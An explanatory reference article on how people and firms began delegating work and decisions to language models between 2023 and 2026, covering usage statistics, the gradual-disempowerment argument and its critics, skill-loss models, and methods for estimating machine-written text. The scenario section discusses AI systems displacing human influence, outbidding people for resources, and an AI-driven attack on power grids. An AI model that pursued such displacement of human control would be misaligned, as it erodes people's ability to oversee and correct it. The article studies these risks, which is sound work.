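# Early delegation of knowledge work and decisions to language models, 2023 to 2026

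## What does it mean to delegate work or a decision to a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large amount of writing. Companies train it further to follow instructions, so that people can ask in ordinary words for an answer, a summary or working code. Most people know the technology as a chatbot, a window where they type to a model and read its reply. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. An agent is a model that carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, OpenAI's agent Dots works through its own virtual computer and can book a table, order groceries or draft emails, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Businesses also build models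 into their own software, which exchanges text with the model through an application programming interface (API), and this API traffic does not require a person to type in a chat window.

Delegating to a language model means giving it a task or decision that a person would otherwise have handled. Between 2023 and 2026, people and organisations began to do this with letters, reports, software, customer complaints and personal dilemmas. Some researchers fear that such delegation could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces the human participation that kept these responsive to people. Whether the fear is reasonable depends a good deal on what people delegate. Most statistics don't show this, because they count all "use" together, from checking spelling to making decisions about somebody's money.

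### One refund, four arrangements

A customer writes to an online shop that her 80-dollar headphones stopped working after five weeks. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 30 days and guarantees its products against faults for a year, so it owes her a refund. Suppose the model makes the plausible mistake of applying the 30-day rule and refuses the refund.

In the mildest arrangement, the model drafts a reply and a clerk edits it. If the draft refuses a refund that the customer should get, the clerk, who has read the complaint, rewrites the letter. Correcting the mistake takes a minute, and the customer never learns of it. The model is helping the clerk, who still does the job but starts from a draft instead of a blank page.

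Now suppose the clerk has 200 replies a day to get through and clicks "approve" on the model's letters without reading them. This is nominally task delegation, in which the model produces the work and a person decides what to do with it, but the refusal goes out exactly as the model wrote it. The clerk could still catch the error by reading the letter, but the first person likely to notice is the customer, and only if she knows about the guarantee. A supervisor who reads a sample of each week's letters might also catch it.

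The shop may then stop requiring the click. It lets the model grant or refuse refunds of up to 100 dollars and sends larger claims to the clerk. This is decision delegation, because the model's answer determines the outcome. No employee sees the headphone case, though the customer can object if the shop gives her a person to object to, and an auditor can check the log afterwards. Wrongly refused refunds are more likely to be discovered than wrongly granted ones, because only a customer who was wrongly refused has a reason to write again. The 100-dollar limit caps the loss on each case but not the number of cases.

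Consumer agents raise the same problem with the roles reversed. American subscribers can authorise purchases through Dots, and RTTNews describes a new activity view where users can follow the agent's open tasks and stop them. A buyer who is watching can therefore catch an error as it happens.

Finally, the shop has the model set the refund policy, and the model writes a rule that forbids refunds after 30 days, whatever the reason. Every later refusal follows the rule, so an auditor who compares decisions with the policy finds nothing wrong, and a clerk who reviews the headphone case confirms the refusal. The error now affects all customers instead of one. Somebody has to judge the policy itself to catch the error, perhaps a manager who remembers the guarantee, a regulator, or a court. The shop has delegated the decision if the rule takes effect by itself, but only the drafting if a manager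 reads the rule first and could reject it.

The model could have the same accuracy score on refund requests in the first three arrangements, but a wrong refusal reaches the customer in only two of them. The harm from errors therefore depends on who looks at the answer and when, as well as on the model's accuracy.

### Users, output and discretion

Studies of delegation measure different things under similar names. Many count users: the share of people, workers or firms that turn to a model at all. Others estimate output, meaning the share of some body of text or code that models produced. Rather few look at discretion, that is, how much a model may settle before a person checks it. (Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a whole task, and augmentation, where user and model work on it together, which is a rough gauge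 of discretion.)

These quantities can change independently. Suppose a company has 100 clerks who each write the same number of letters. In January, 20 of them each use a model to draft half their letters, so the model drafts 10 percent of the company's mail. By June, 80 clerks use it, but each for only one letter in eight. The number of users has quadrupled, but the model still drafts 10 percent of the mail. In December, the company lets the model send its drafts without a clerk's approval. This is the only change that removes a person from the decision, but a survey that measured only users or output would miss it, because neither has changed since June.

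OpenAI's announcements show that user numbers and API traffic can grow at different rates. The programmer Simon Willison attended the company's developer conference in October 2025 and recorded the chief executive's comparison with 2023 in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). Weekly ChatGPT users had risen eightfold, from 100 million to more than 800 million, while API traffic had risen thirtyfold, from 200 million to 6 billion tokens a minute (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A later company post gave more than 900 million weekly users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so the user count had grown by about an eighth since the conference while API traffic had more than doubled.

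The token figure counts what models read as well as what they write, so it does not measure how much work people handed over. An agent that rereads a long file at every step adds many tokens without finishing anything. The figure also does not show whether a person checked the result.

### How many people use ChatGPT

OpenAI has released its user numbers piecemeal since 2023. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an item on a Chinese technology news site, compiles them into a series.

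| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users, as OpenAI stated them |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |
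| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT's growth has slowed, from about 550 million weekly users added in the year to October 2025 to about 400 million in the year after. OpenAI gave practically the same rounded figure for weekly users in early autumn and in December 2026, so these figures don't show whether growth continued in between. By December the company also reported more than 100 million paying customers, or roughly one user in twelve.

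These are all the company's own counts, and their scope varies slightly. The billion "active users" that OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* dates ChatGPT's own billion to August and quotes OpenAI's description of the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which leaves some doubt about what that figure included. An outside estimate still makes the order of magnitude credible. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, and a monthly count should be higher than a weekly one. The same method gave Google's Gemini 662 million, while Google claimed 900 million.

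User growth also overstates delegation because people use ChatGPT for things they would otherwise look up with a search engine. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, says that early use was mostly help with writing and coding, and that over the past year people had moved into looking up people, places and products, and asking about health and finance. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a museum's opening hours is using it in place of a search engine. She hasn't handed over a decision, or work that another person would have done for her.

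### How many firms use AI

The longest-running official series on AI use by American firms comes from a survey that the U.S. Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. The series begins in September 2023, but the question has changed twice. The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. From 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked about use "in any business function".

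Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, compared the last results under the old wording with the first under the new. The share of firms answering yes jumped from 10 to 17.3 percent in about two months. Very little of that increase can be new adoption, because the new wording allowed more firms to answer yes, such as a bakery that used a model only for its advertising.

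The other change came on 19 October 2026. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Bureau reworded its question to match. Willison (2026) documents this in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports the first results from that collection period.

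| Period | Wording | Firms using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% | Goldschlag |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% | Goldschlag |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% | Goldschlag |
| To 3 May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 5 to 18 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% | IBTimes UK |
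| 19 October to 1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% | IBTimes UK |

The small drop at the end probably does not reflect a decline in use. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent at the same time, and among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from about 27 to 28 percent. The timing suggests that the new name may have caused the confusion, but nobody has established this.

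Other surveys give far higher numbers for the same country. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three figures for the end of 2025: 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. These can all be true. For example, if an economy had nine shops with five employees each, none of which used AI, and one company where 60 of the 255 employees used it, then 10 percent of firms would use AI, 20 percent of workers would use it, and 85 percent of workers would be at a firm that used it. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and hold 56 percent of the jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that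 the Census survey's figure rises from 18 to 32 percent when researchers weight firms by employment.

The Census question also covers AI in general, and its original examples included machine learning and voice recognition. In the survey that produced the 78 percent figure, only 54 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used language models.

Use is shallow in most places. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers had used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it roughly every day of the previous week, by the daily-use measure that Allen cites. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, that executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on their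 firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 часа* that also promotes a training course, gives results from an October 2026 revision of the survey, in which 78 percent of firms used AI and the gain in annual productivity growth was only 0.2 percent. The revision covers seven countries rather than four, so part of the rise from 69 to 78 percent may come from the change of sample.

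Small businesses that have taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme are much more likely than the average firm to use AI, but far fewer of them rely on it than use it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) summarises the bank's August 2026 survey of 2,473 former participants. The share using AI had risen from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent, while 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, the share applying AI to financial analysis and business planning had more than doubled, from 18 to 42 percent, which brings the models closer to decisions about money. About three quarters of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, so in those firms it is largely up to each employee whether anyone reads an AI-drafted refund letter before it goes out.

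## What do disempowerment scenarios predict, and what would early signs look like?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence simply because companies and governments stop needing them, even if no AI system tries to seize power. It argues that this loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. The argument, also published as a position paper at a machine-learning conference, is based on reasoning about the future, and the paper reports no measurements of its own.

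### Why institutions would stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people. One reason is deliberate pressure, as when citizens vote, workers strike and shoppers boycott. They put more weight on the fact that companies, governments and cultural movements cannot function without people, which gives people influence that nobody has to organise. A company needs workers, and workers are also customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate people and to avoid enraging too many of them at once. Ideas need people to believe and repeat them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

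People who are needed can also refuse. The refund clerk who thinks the 30-day rule is illegal can ignore it or complain to her manager, and a soldier can decline to fire on a crowd.

The best historical support for this step comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so such income does not always undo institutions that already work.

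In the next step of the argument, AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could also do the work people would move to. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, which current adoption figures don't establish. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on jobs or productivity.

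If AI is a good enough substitute for human workers, each organisation gains by using it, whatever the effect on everyone else. A shop whose model settles refunds in seconds can undercut a shop that pays clerks to read every complaint. Employers also owe payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments, especially in defence. The pressure to automate can build before the technology is ready. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, leaving employers with fewer skilled applicants and a stronger reason to automate.

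People lose leverage as organisations need fewer of them. Refund clerks can't pressure a shop by striking if it no longer needs them to process refunds. A government that collects most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies loses little when its citizens stop working, and it has less reason to pay for their education.

The state could tax those profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the government for their income just when the government no longer depended on them for revenue. AI companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a blog post by one of the same authors, argues that people keep moving the problem around, trusting the state to rescue the economy, then culture to rescue the state, then the economy or the state to rescue culture.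 This criticism is fair if all three weaken together, but redistribution might work well if wages fell while elections and courts stayed strong.

Another possible remedy is for people who lose their wages to live on shares in the companies that run the AI, and to have AI systems invest for them. A critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the paper's economic argument "unconvincing as stated". Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample, since it entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership would also not protect people who have no assets.

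The critic takes the scenario more seriously if AI systems are somewhat unreliable in serving human wishes, even if they don't seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think reliable systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, since a model that faithfully serves a government or company may do little for the people that organisation no longer needs. So the two sides disagree partly about whose wishes a reliable AI would serve.

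### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In one, relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than before, while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct 90 of every 100 dollars spent in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, to 1,000 dollars, but people direct only 180 of them. They are twice as rich as before, but AI systems decide how to spend 82 percent of the money. Official statistics would show strong growth in output and household income, which makes this kind of loss easy to miss.

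In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or producers might stop making goods for people because other business is more profitable. The political equivalent is a state that treats its citizens as a nuisance to be managed, and the legal equivalent is a set of laws that nobody can follow without an AI system's help.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more violent ending. In her account, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and unemployment, interact and weaken society's ability to recover from shocks, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. In her example, set in 2040, an AI-driven attack hits power grids across three continents when markets are already unstable and people no longer trust what they read.

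In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, people may lose influence without any breakdown, even while services keep improving. In both accounts, it matters whether people could still do the work themselves. That ability gives them leverage in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and helps them get through a crisis in the other.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both scenarios leave out the people who would object. Their feedback loops only reinforce the danger, he argues, whereas societies usually push back against disruptive technology. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

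Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not they are true, just as customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. They also form movements and countermovements. Early technical and legal choices become hard to reverse, and the European Union, the United States and China may deploy AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. Some users will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resist them as a threat to their freedom. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before that AI exists.

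Some of these mechanisms could also contribute to disempowerment. If early choices are hard to reverse, early delegation is too, and users who love their AI companions may vote against restricting them. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry. He also acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

His claim that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is also too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the path to catastrophe as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she asks how anyone could tell when corrective feedback is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to whether the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check.

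Their paper came out before the critique but contains partial answers to it. A government with advanced AI might predict and suppress a revolt before it became a threat. Differences between countries may not help much either, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that don't. The strongest economies might then be those where people have the least influence. Rules that require human involvement have a similar problem, because the more such a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it.

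The answer about revolt, though, assumes very capable surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it applies only to a late stage. Opposition can form years earlier, when workers can still strike and voters can still replace their government, and Jedlička's objection is strongest in this period. If he is right, an early sign would be some organisations taking work back from models because people object, even where the models perform well. But he doesn't specify how much resistance would be enough, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

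### Five signs to look for

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money they spend unsupervised, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. These suit a society in which the process is well advanced. The following five signs are this reference's own reading of what the scenarios imply for the early delegation of work and decisions to language models:

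1. Delegation spreads to more people, organisations and kinds of work.
2. People hand over whole tasks and weighty decisions, and check the results less.
3. People become less able to do the work without the model.
4. Those who would rather not delegate pay a rising price for refusing.
5. Work does not return to people when the model fails or its provider withdraws it.

Adoption figures for language models are equally compatible with disempowerment and with a useful product selling well. Most households in rich countries have delegated their laundry to a machine without losing any say over the economy. People still decide what to wash, can see whether it came out clean, and can buy another machine or wash by hand if theirs breaks. The spread of delegation still matters because the disempowerment scenarios cannot happen without it, so a lasting fall in delegation would count against them.

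A decline in checking is more informative, but it may only mean that models have become more reliable. Hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator, because calculators are almost always right. If a model's error rate halves, a clerk can reasonably read fewer of its letters. The decline is worrying when errors remain common or serious, or when nobody would notice if they became so. The stakes also matter, since an unchecked refund policy can do more harm than an unchecked birthday message. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, counts deference as disempowering only if it leads people to distorted beliefs, or to value judgements or actions that are not authentically their own.

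People lose skills whenever technology changes, and much of this is harmless. The loss matters when people still need the skill to judge the model's work or take over from it. An organisation can also lose a skill while its experienced staff keep it, if beginners never learn enough to replace them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that delegation threatens the apprenticeships that train junior staff, because the tasks they learn on are among the most likely to go to AI agents.

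If people who refuse to use AI faced a growing disadvantage, that would show that delegation is becoming less voluntary. They might lose a contract, earn less, or be excluded from a service that people can reach only through an AI system, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. Refusing any popular technology brings some disadvantage, so this would support the scenarios only if the disadvantage grew because others had delegated. For instance, a translator who works without a model might be as fast as she ever was but find that clients now expect every job overnight.

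The most direct of these tests is whether work returns to people when a model fails, but the failure has to be long or repeated. If a model is offline for an hour, staff may sensibly wait. If it is unavailable for a month, or keeps making expensive mistakes, and the firm still cannot or will not give the work to people, the firm has lost an option it used to have. A firm that rehires its clerks after a bad year with a chatbot has kept that option. Moving the work to a competing model keeps the firm independent of one supplier, but does not return the work to people.

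Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it matters more whether the signs occur together and cause one another. For example, dependence would reinforce itself if delegation weakened people's skills and so made later delegation harder to refuse. Later sections cover the evidence on skill loss and on whether firms can resist or reverse delegation, because either could follow a different pattern from adoption.

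### How skill loss could keep work with a worse model

An invented example shows how one sign could lead to another. An analyst writes reports with a quality of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model writes them with a quality of 0.75. She wants each report to be as good as possible, so she delegates them all. Each quarter without practice reduces her own quality by 5 percent. After a year, the model's quality falls to 0.65, perhaps because its provider replaces it with a cheaper version.

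If she had lost no skill, she would now take the work back, since 0.70 is better than 0.65. But her quality has fallen to 0.57, so she continues to delegate to a model that is worse than she used to be. The outcome depends on when the model declines:

| Quarters of delegation | Her unaided quality | Her choice if the model falls to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Writes the reports herself |
| 1 | 0.67 | Writes the reports herself |
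| 2 | 0.63 | Delegates |
| 3 | 0.60 | Delegates |
| 4 | 0.57 | Delegates |

None of her choices looks foolish at the time. During the first year, delegation improves every report by 0.05. Afterwards, every report is 0.05 worse than it would have been if she had kept writing, so by the end of the second year she has lost as much as she gained. If the provider had withdrawn the model, quality would have dropped immediately from 0.75 to 0.57.

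The example depends on her considering only the next report. If she took a longer view, she might accept some poor reports while she relearned the work, or write one report in four herself from the beginning. An employer who pays by the report might not let her do either. The 5 percent figure is also invented. At 1 percent a quarter, her quality would be 0.67 after a year and she would take the work back.

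Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study this loop mathematically. In their model, θ is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of tasks that the person delegates. Both change over time:

$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right]$$

$$\dot{p} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

In the first equation, a person's skill grows with the tasks they do and shrinks with those they delegate, and Δ sets the strength of forgetting. In the second, the person delegates more when the AI's skill, θₐ, exceeds their own and less when it falls short, and κ sets how quickly their habits change.

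If a person delegates a fixed share of tasks, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With Δ at 2, the value in Huang and Vishnoi's main examples, someone who always delegates 30 percent of tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.54. If the person instead adjusts the share according to results, there are two stable outcomes. They either do everything themselves and become highly skilled, or delegate everything and lose the skill completely. Small differences at the start can determine which one occurs. In one example, a learner with a skill of 0.4 begins by delegating 30 percent of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The learner's results are better at first than they would have been without AI, but worse in the long run.

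With a better AI, people can reach the low-skill outcome from more starting points. The initial gain can also last longer, which gives them less reason to suspect a problem. Huang and Vishnoi found the same general pattern when they varied their assumptions, for example by letting people learn from the AI's work. They did not fit the model to data on real users, and they present it as a description of possible patterns. They also assume that people react only to current performance, as the analyst does. This leaves out deliberate measures that would break the loop, such as a teacher banning AI from some exercises or a hospital scheduling regular practice without it.

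In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) are more pessimistic about recovering lost skills. In their model, people learn more slowly when they have little skill to build on. Someone who has stopped using AI improves almost nine times as fast at a capability of 0.5 as at 0.02. Recovery from near zero is therefore so slow that withdrawing the AI barely helps on any practical timescale.

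This slow recovery follows from how Park and colleagues wrote the learning equation, and the evidence for it is weak. In each of four fields, including medicine and aviation, they chose a rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline, and they could have matched a decline of almost any size. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Nearly all of those scores date from before ChatGPT, and other causes could have produced the same decline. Testing the prediction would require measuring how quickly people's performance recovers after they lose access to a language model.

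## How can anyone estimate how much text was written by machines?

Researchers can estimate how much text language models wrote by measuring small differences in style, such as the adjectives that models overuse. They have to study the text itself because surveys can count the people who use models but can't show how much text the models produce, and a letter or web page seldom records what wrote it. Liang, Izzo and colleagues found in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) that after ChatGPT's release, sentences in peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, were about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as before. People use the word too, so its presence doesn't prove that a model wrote a particular review, but the change in its frequency across thousands of reviews gives a rough estimate of how much of the text came from models.

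### The mixture method

Suppose that a marker word appears in 1 percent of the documents people write and in 11 percent of those a model writes. A researcher finds it in 3 percent of a large collection of unknown origin. If $a$ is the machine-written share of the collection, then

$$(1-a)\times 1\% + a\times 11\% = 3\%$$

and $a$ is 20 percent.

An estimate based on one word is unreliable, so Liang and colleagues use all adjectives except technical terms. They take the human frequencies from conference reviews that predate ChatGPT. For the machine frequencies, they give a language model the papers under review and the conference's reviewer instructions, and have it write reviews. They then count how many human sentences and how many machine sentences contain each adjective.

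From these counts they calculate $P(x)$, the probability that a human sentence would contain exactly the adjectives in sentence $x$, and $Q(x)$, the same probability for a machine sentence. Each is a product of the probabilities that the adjectives in the sentence would appear and that all the others would not. This treats adjectives as independent of one another, which is a simplification. The estimate is the value of $a$ that maximises

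$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\sum_i \log\left[(1-a)P(x_i)+aQ(x_i)\right]$$

or, in words, the share that would make the observed sentences most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. With a single word it gives the same 20 percent as the equation above, and with hundreds of adjectives it finds the best compromise among them. The result is a share of sentences, and the method never decides whether a particular review came from a model.

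To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with machine-written ones in known proportions. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for two conferences and less than 2.4 for a third. They stayed accurate when the test reviews were generated with a different prompt, but all the models were of the 2023 generation.

The method also assumes that the human reference text resembles what people in the collection would have written unaided. When it doesn't, the method can mistake human writing for machine writing. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied the method to computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT, and it attributed 1.9 percent of ordinary research papers and 13.1 percent of review papers to models. Review papers, which summarise other research, may contain more of the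 adjectives common in model-written text. Elazar and Antoniak used these false readings to correct their later estimates. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) instead builds separate reference texts for each country and field, so that local habits of style aren't mistaken for machine writing.

### Excess vocabulary

The mixture method requires a guess about which models people use and what they ask for. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) avoid this guess by using no machine-written reference text. They borrow the idea of excess mortality, the number of deaths in a pandemic above the number expected from earlier years. For each word in the abstracts of biomedical papers, they extend the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and subtract this projection from the observed frequency. They leave out 2023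 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.

In the invented example, if the projected frequency of the marker word is 1 percent and the observed frequency is 3 percent, the gap is 2 percentage points. If nothing else made the word more popular, at least 2 percent of the documents must have passed through a model. The true share is 20 percent. The gap is smaller because the model uses the word in only some of its documents. It equals the true share multiplied by the difference between the machine and human frequencies, here 20 percent of 10 points.

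Researchers can raise this lower bound by counting abstracts that contain any word from a list. Kobak and colleagues tried a list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", and another of 222 rarer words. Both gave a bound of about 11 percent for early 2024. The version they published in 2025, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, puts the bound at 13.5 percent for all of 2024.

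Vocabulary also changes without language models, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its projected frequency by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced larger jumps, but almost entirely in words for subject matter, such as "lockdown". The excess words of 2024 were nearly all style words, which a new disease or research topic would not explain.

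Small gaps between actual and projected word use are less reliable. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports slight excesses even in projections that end before ChatGPT's release. Choosing the words with the largest gaps can also exaggerate the total, because some of those gaps are due to chance. The Korean study guards against this by selecting words in one half of its journals and measuring the gap in the other half.

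### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier, or detector, assesses one document at a time. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network. According to Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company, it trains the network on human texts paired with machine-written counterparts, called "synthetic mirrors", and concentrates on human texts that are hard for the network to classify. Other detectors, such as the open-source Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a pair of language models and need no labelled examples.

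A detector can flag a human text as machine-written, which is a false positive, or miss a machine-written text, which is a false negative. Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Suppose that a detector flags 10 percent of a collection. Tests have shown that it flags 1 percent of human texts and 90 percent of machine-written ones. The machine-written share is then

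$$\frac{10\%-1\%}{90\%-1\%}\approx 10.1\%$$

In a collection of 1,000 documents, about 101 would be machine-written. The detector would flag 91 of them and 9 of the 899 human documents, for a total of 100. This total is close to the true count because the errors nearly cancel, but the detector would be wrong about 9 of the 100 authors it flagged.

This calculation, called the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses the same equation as the mixture example. A marker word works as a very weak detector that flags 1 percent of human documents and 11 percent of machine-written ones. The excess-vocabulary method calculates only the top of the fraction, so it gives a lower bound.

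The correction works only if the detector's error rates are the same on the collection as they were in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes this point when applying the correction to a different kind of classifier. If the detector's false-positive rate were 5 percent on these documents, the share would be 5.9 percent instead of 10.1 percent.

### How reliable are detectors now?

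Early detectors of machine-written text were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that seven popular detectors of that period wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

The best detectors have since become very accurate on undisguised text. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected about 2,000 human passages, from news articles to résumés, and had four models write counterparts. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages and generally below 1 percent on short ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on longer texts but poorly on very short ones. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both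 correctly classified 200 human texts and every text from a set of recent models. Even with no errors on 200 human texts, a detector's actual false-positive rate could be about 1.5 percent, which would distort estimates for a collection where few documents are machine-written.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Pangram's commercial version flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. They set the free version's threshold to flag 1 percent of human texts in a standard test, but on old web pages it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. Its mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Both versions were weaker in languages other than English, where the free one caught 36 percent of machine-written test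 documents and the commercial one 71 percent.

So a detector's error rate depends on its version and on the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimate the machine-written share and the error rates together, allowing the false-positive rate to vary by page language, page length and type of site. This more elaborate form of the correction above carries the uncertainty about the error rates into the final estimate.

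Two good detectors can give different totals. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it hadn't. The detectors agreed on 88.2 percent of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram had flagged an article that GPTZero classified as human-written, so a count based on GPTZero would have been lower.

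### Editing or authorship?

A scientist may ask a model to correct her grammar, rewrite her paragraph, or turn her notes into a full text. None of the methods can show who had the ideas, and they differ in how much of a model's help they count as machine writing. Liang and colleagues found that their estimate hardly changed when they had ChatGPT proofread human reviews. But when they had a model expand a bare outline of a human review into full prose, their method counted the result as machine-written, although the judgements were the reviewer's. The excess-vocabulary method counts any abstract to which a model added the words that models overuse, however small the model's contribution.

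Detectors often flag text that a model has rewritten. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. A model then rewrote each abstract to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the rewritten older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. Karr and colleagues treat this as a risk to honest authors who use AI to polish their prose. However, their prompt asked for a rewrite and not just a grammar check, so a flag is a mistake only if a rewritten text counts as wholly human.

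Some detectors have a "mixed" label for partly machine-written documents, and how researchers count this label can change the results considerably. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI use.

A machine-written share therefore measures output, and says little about discretion.

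### Why an estimate can be wrong or stop rising

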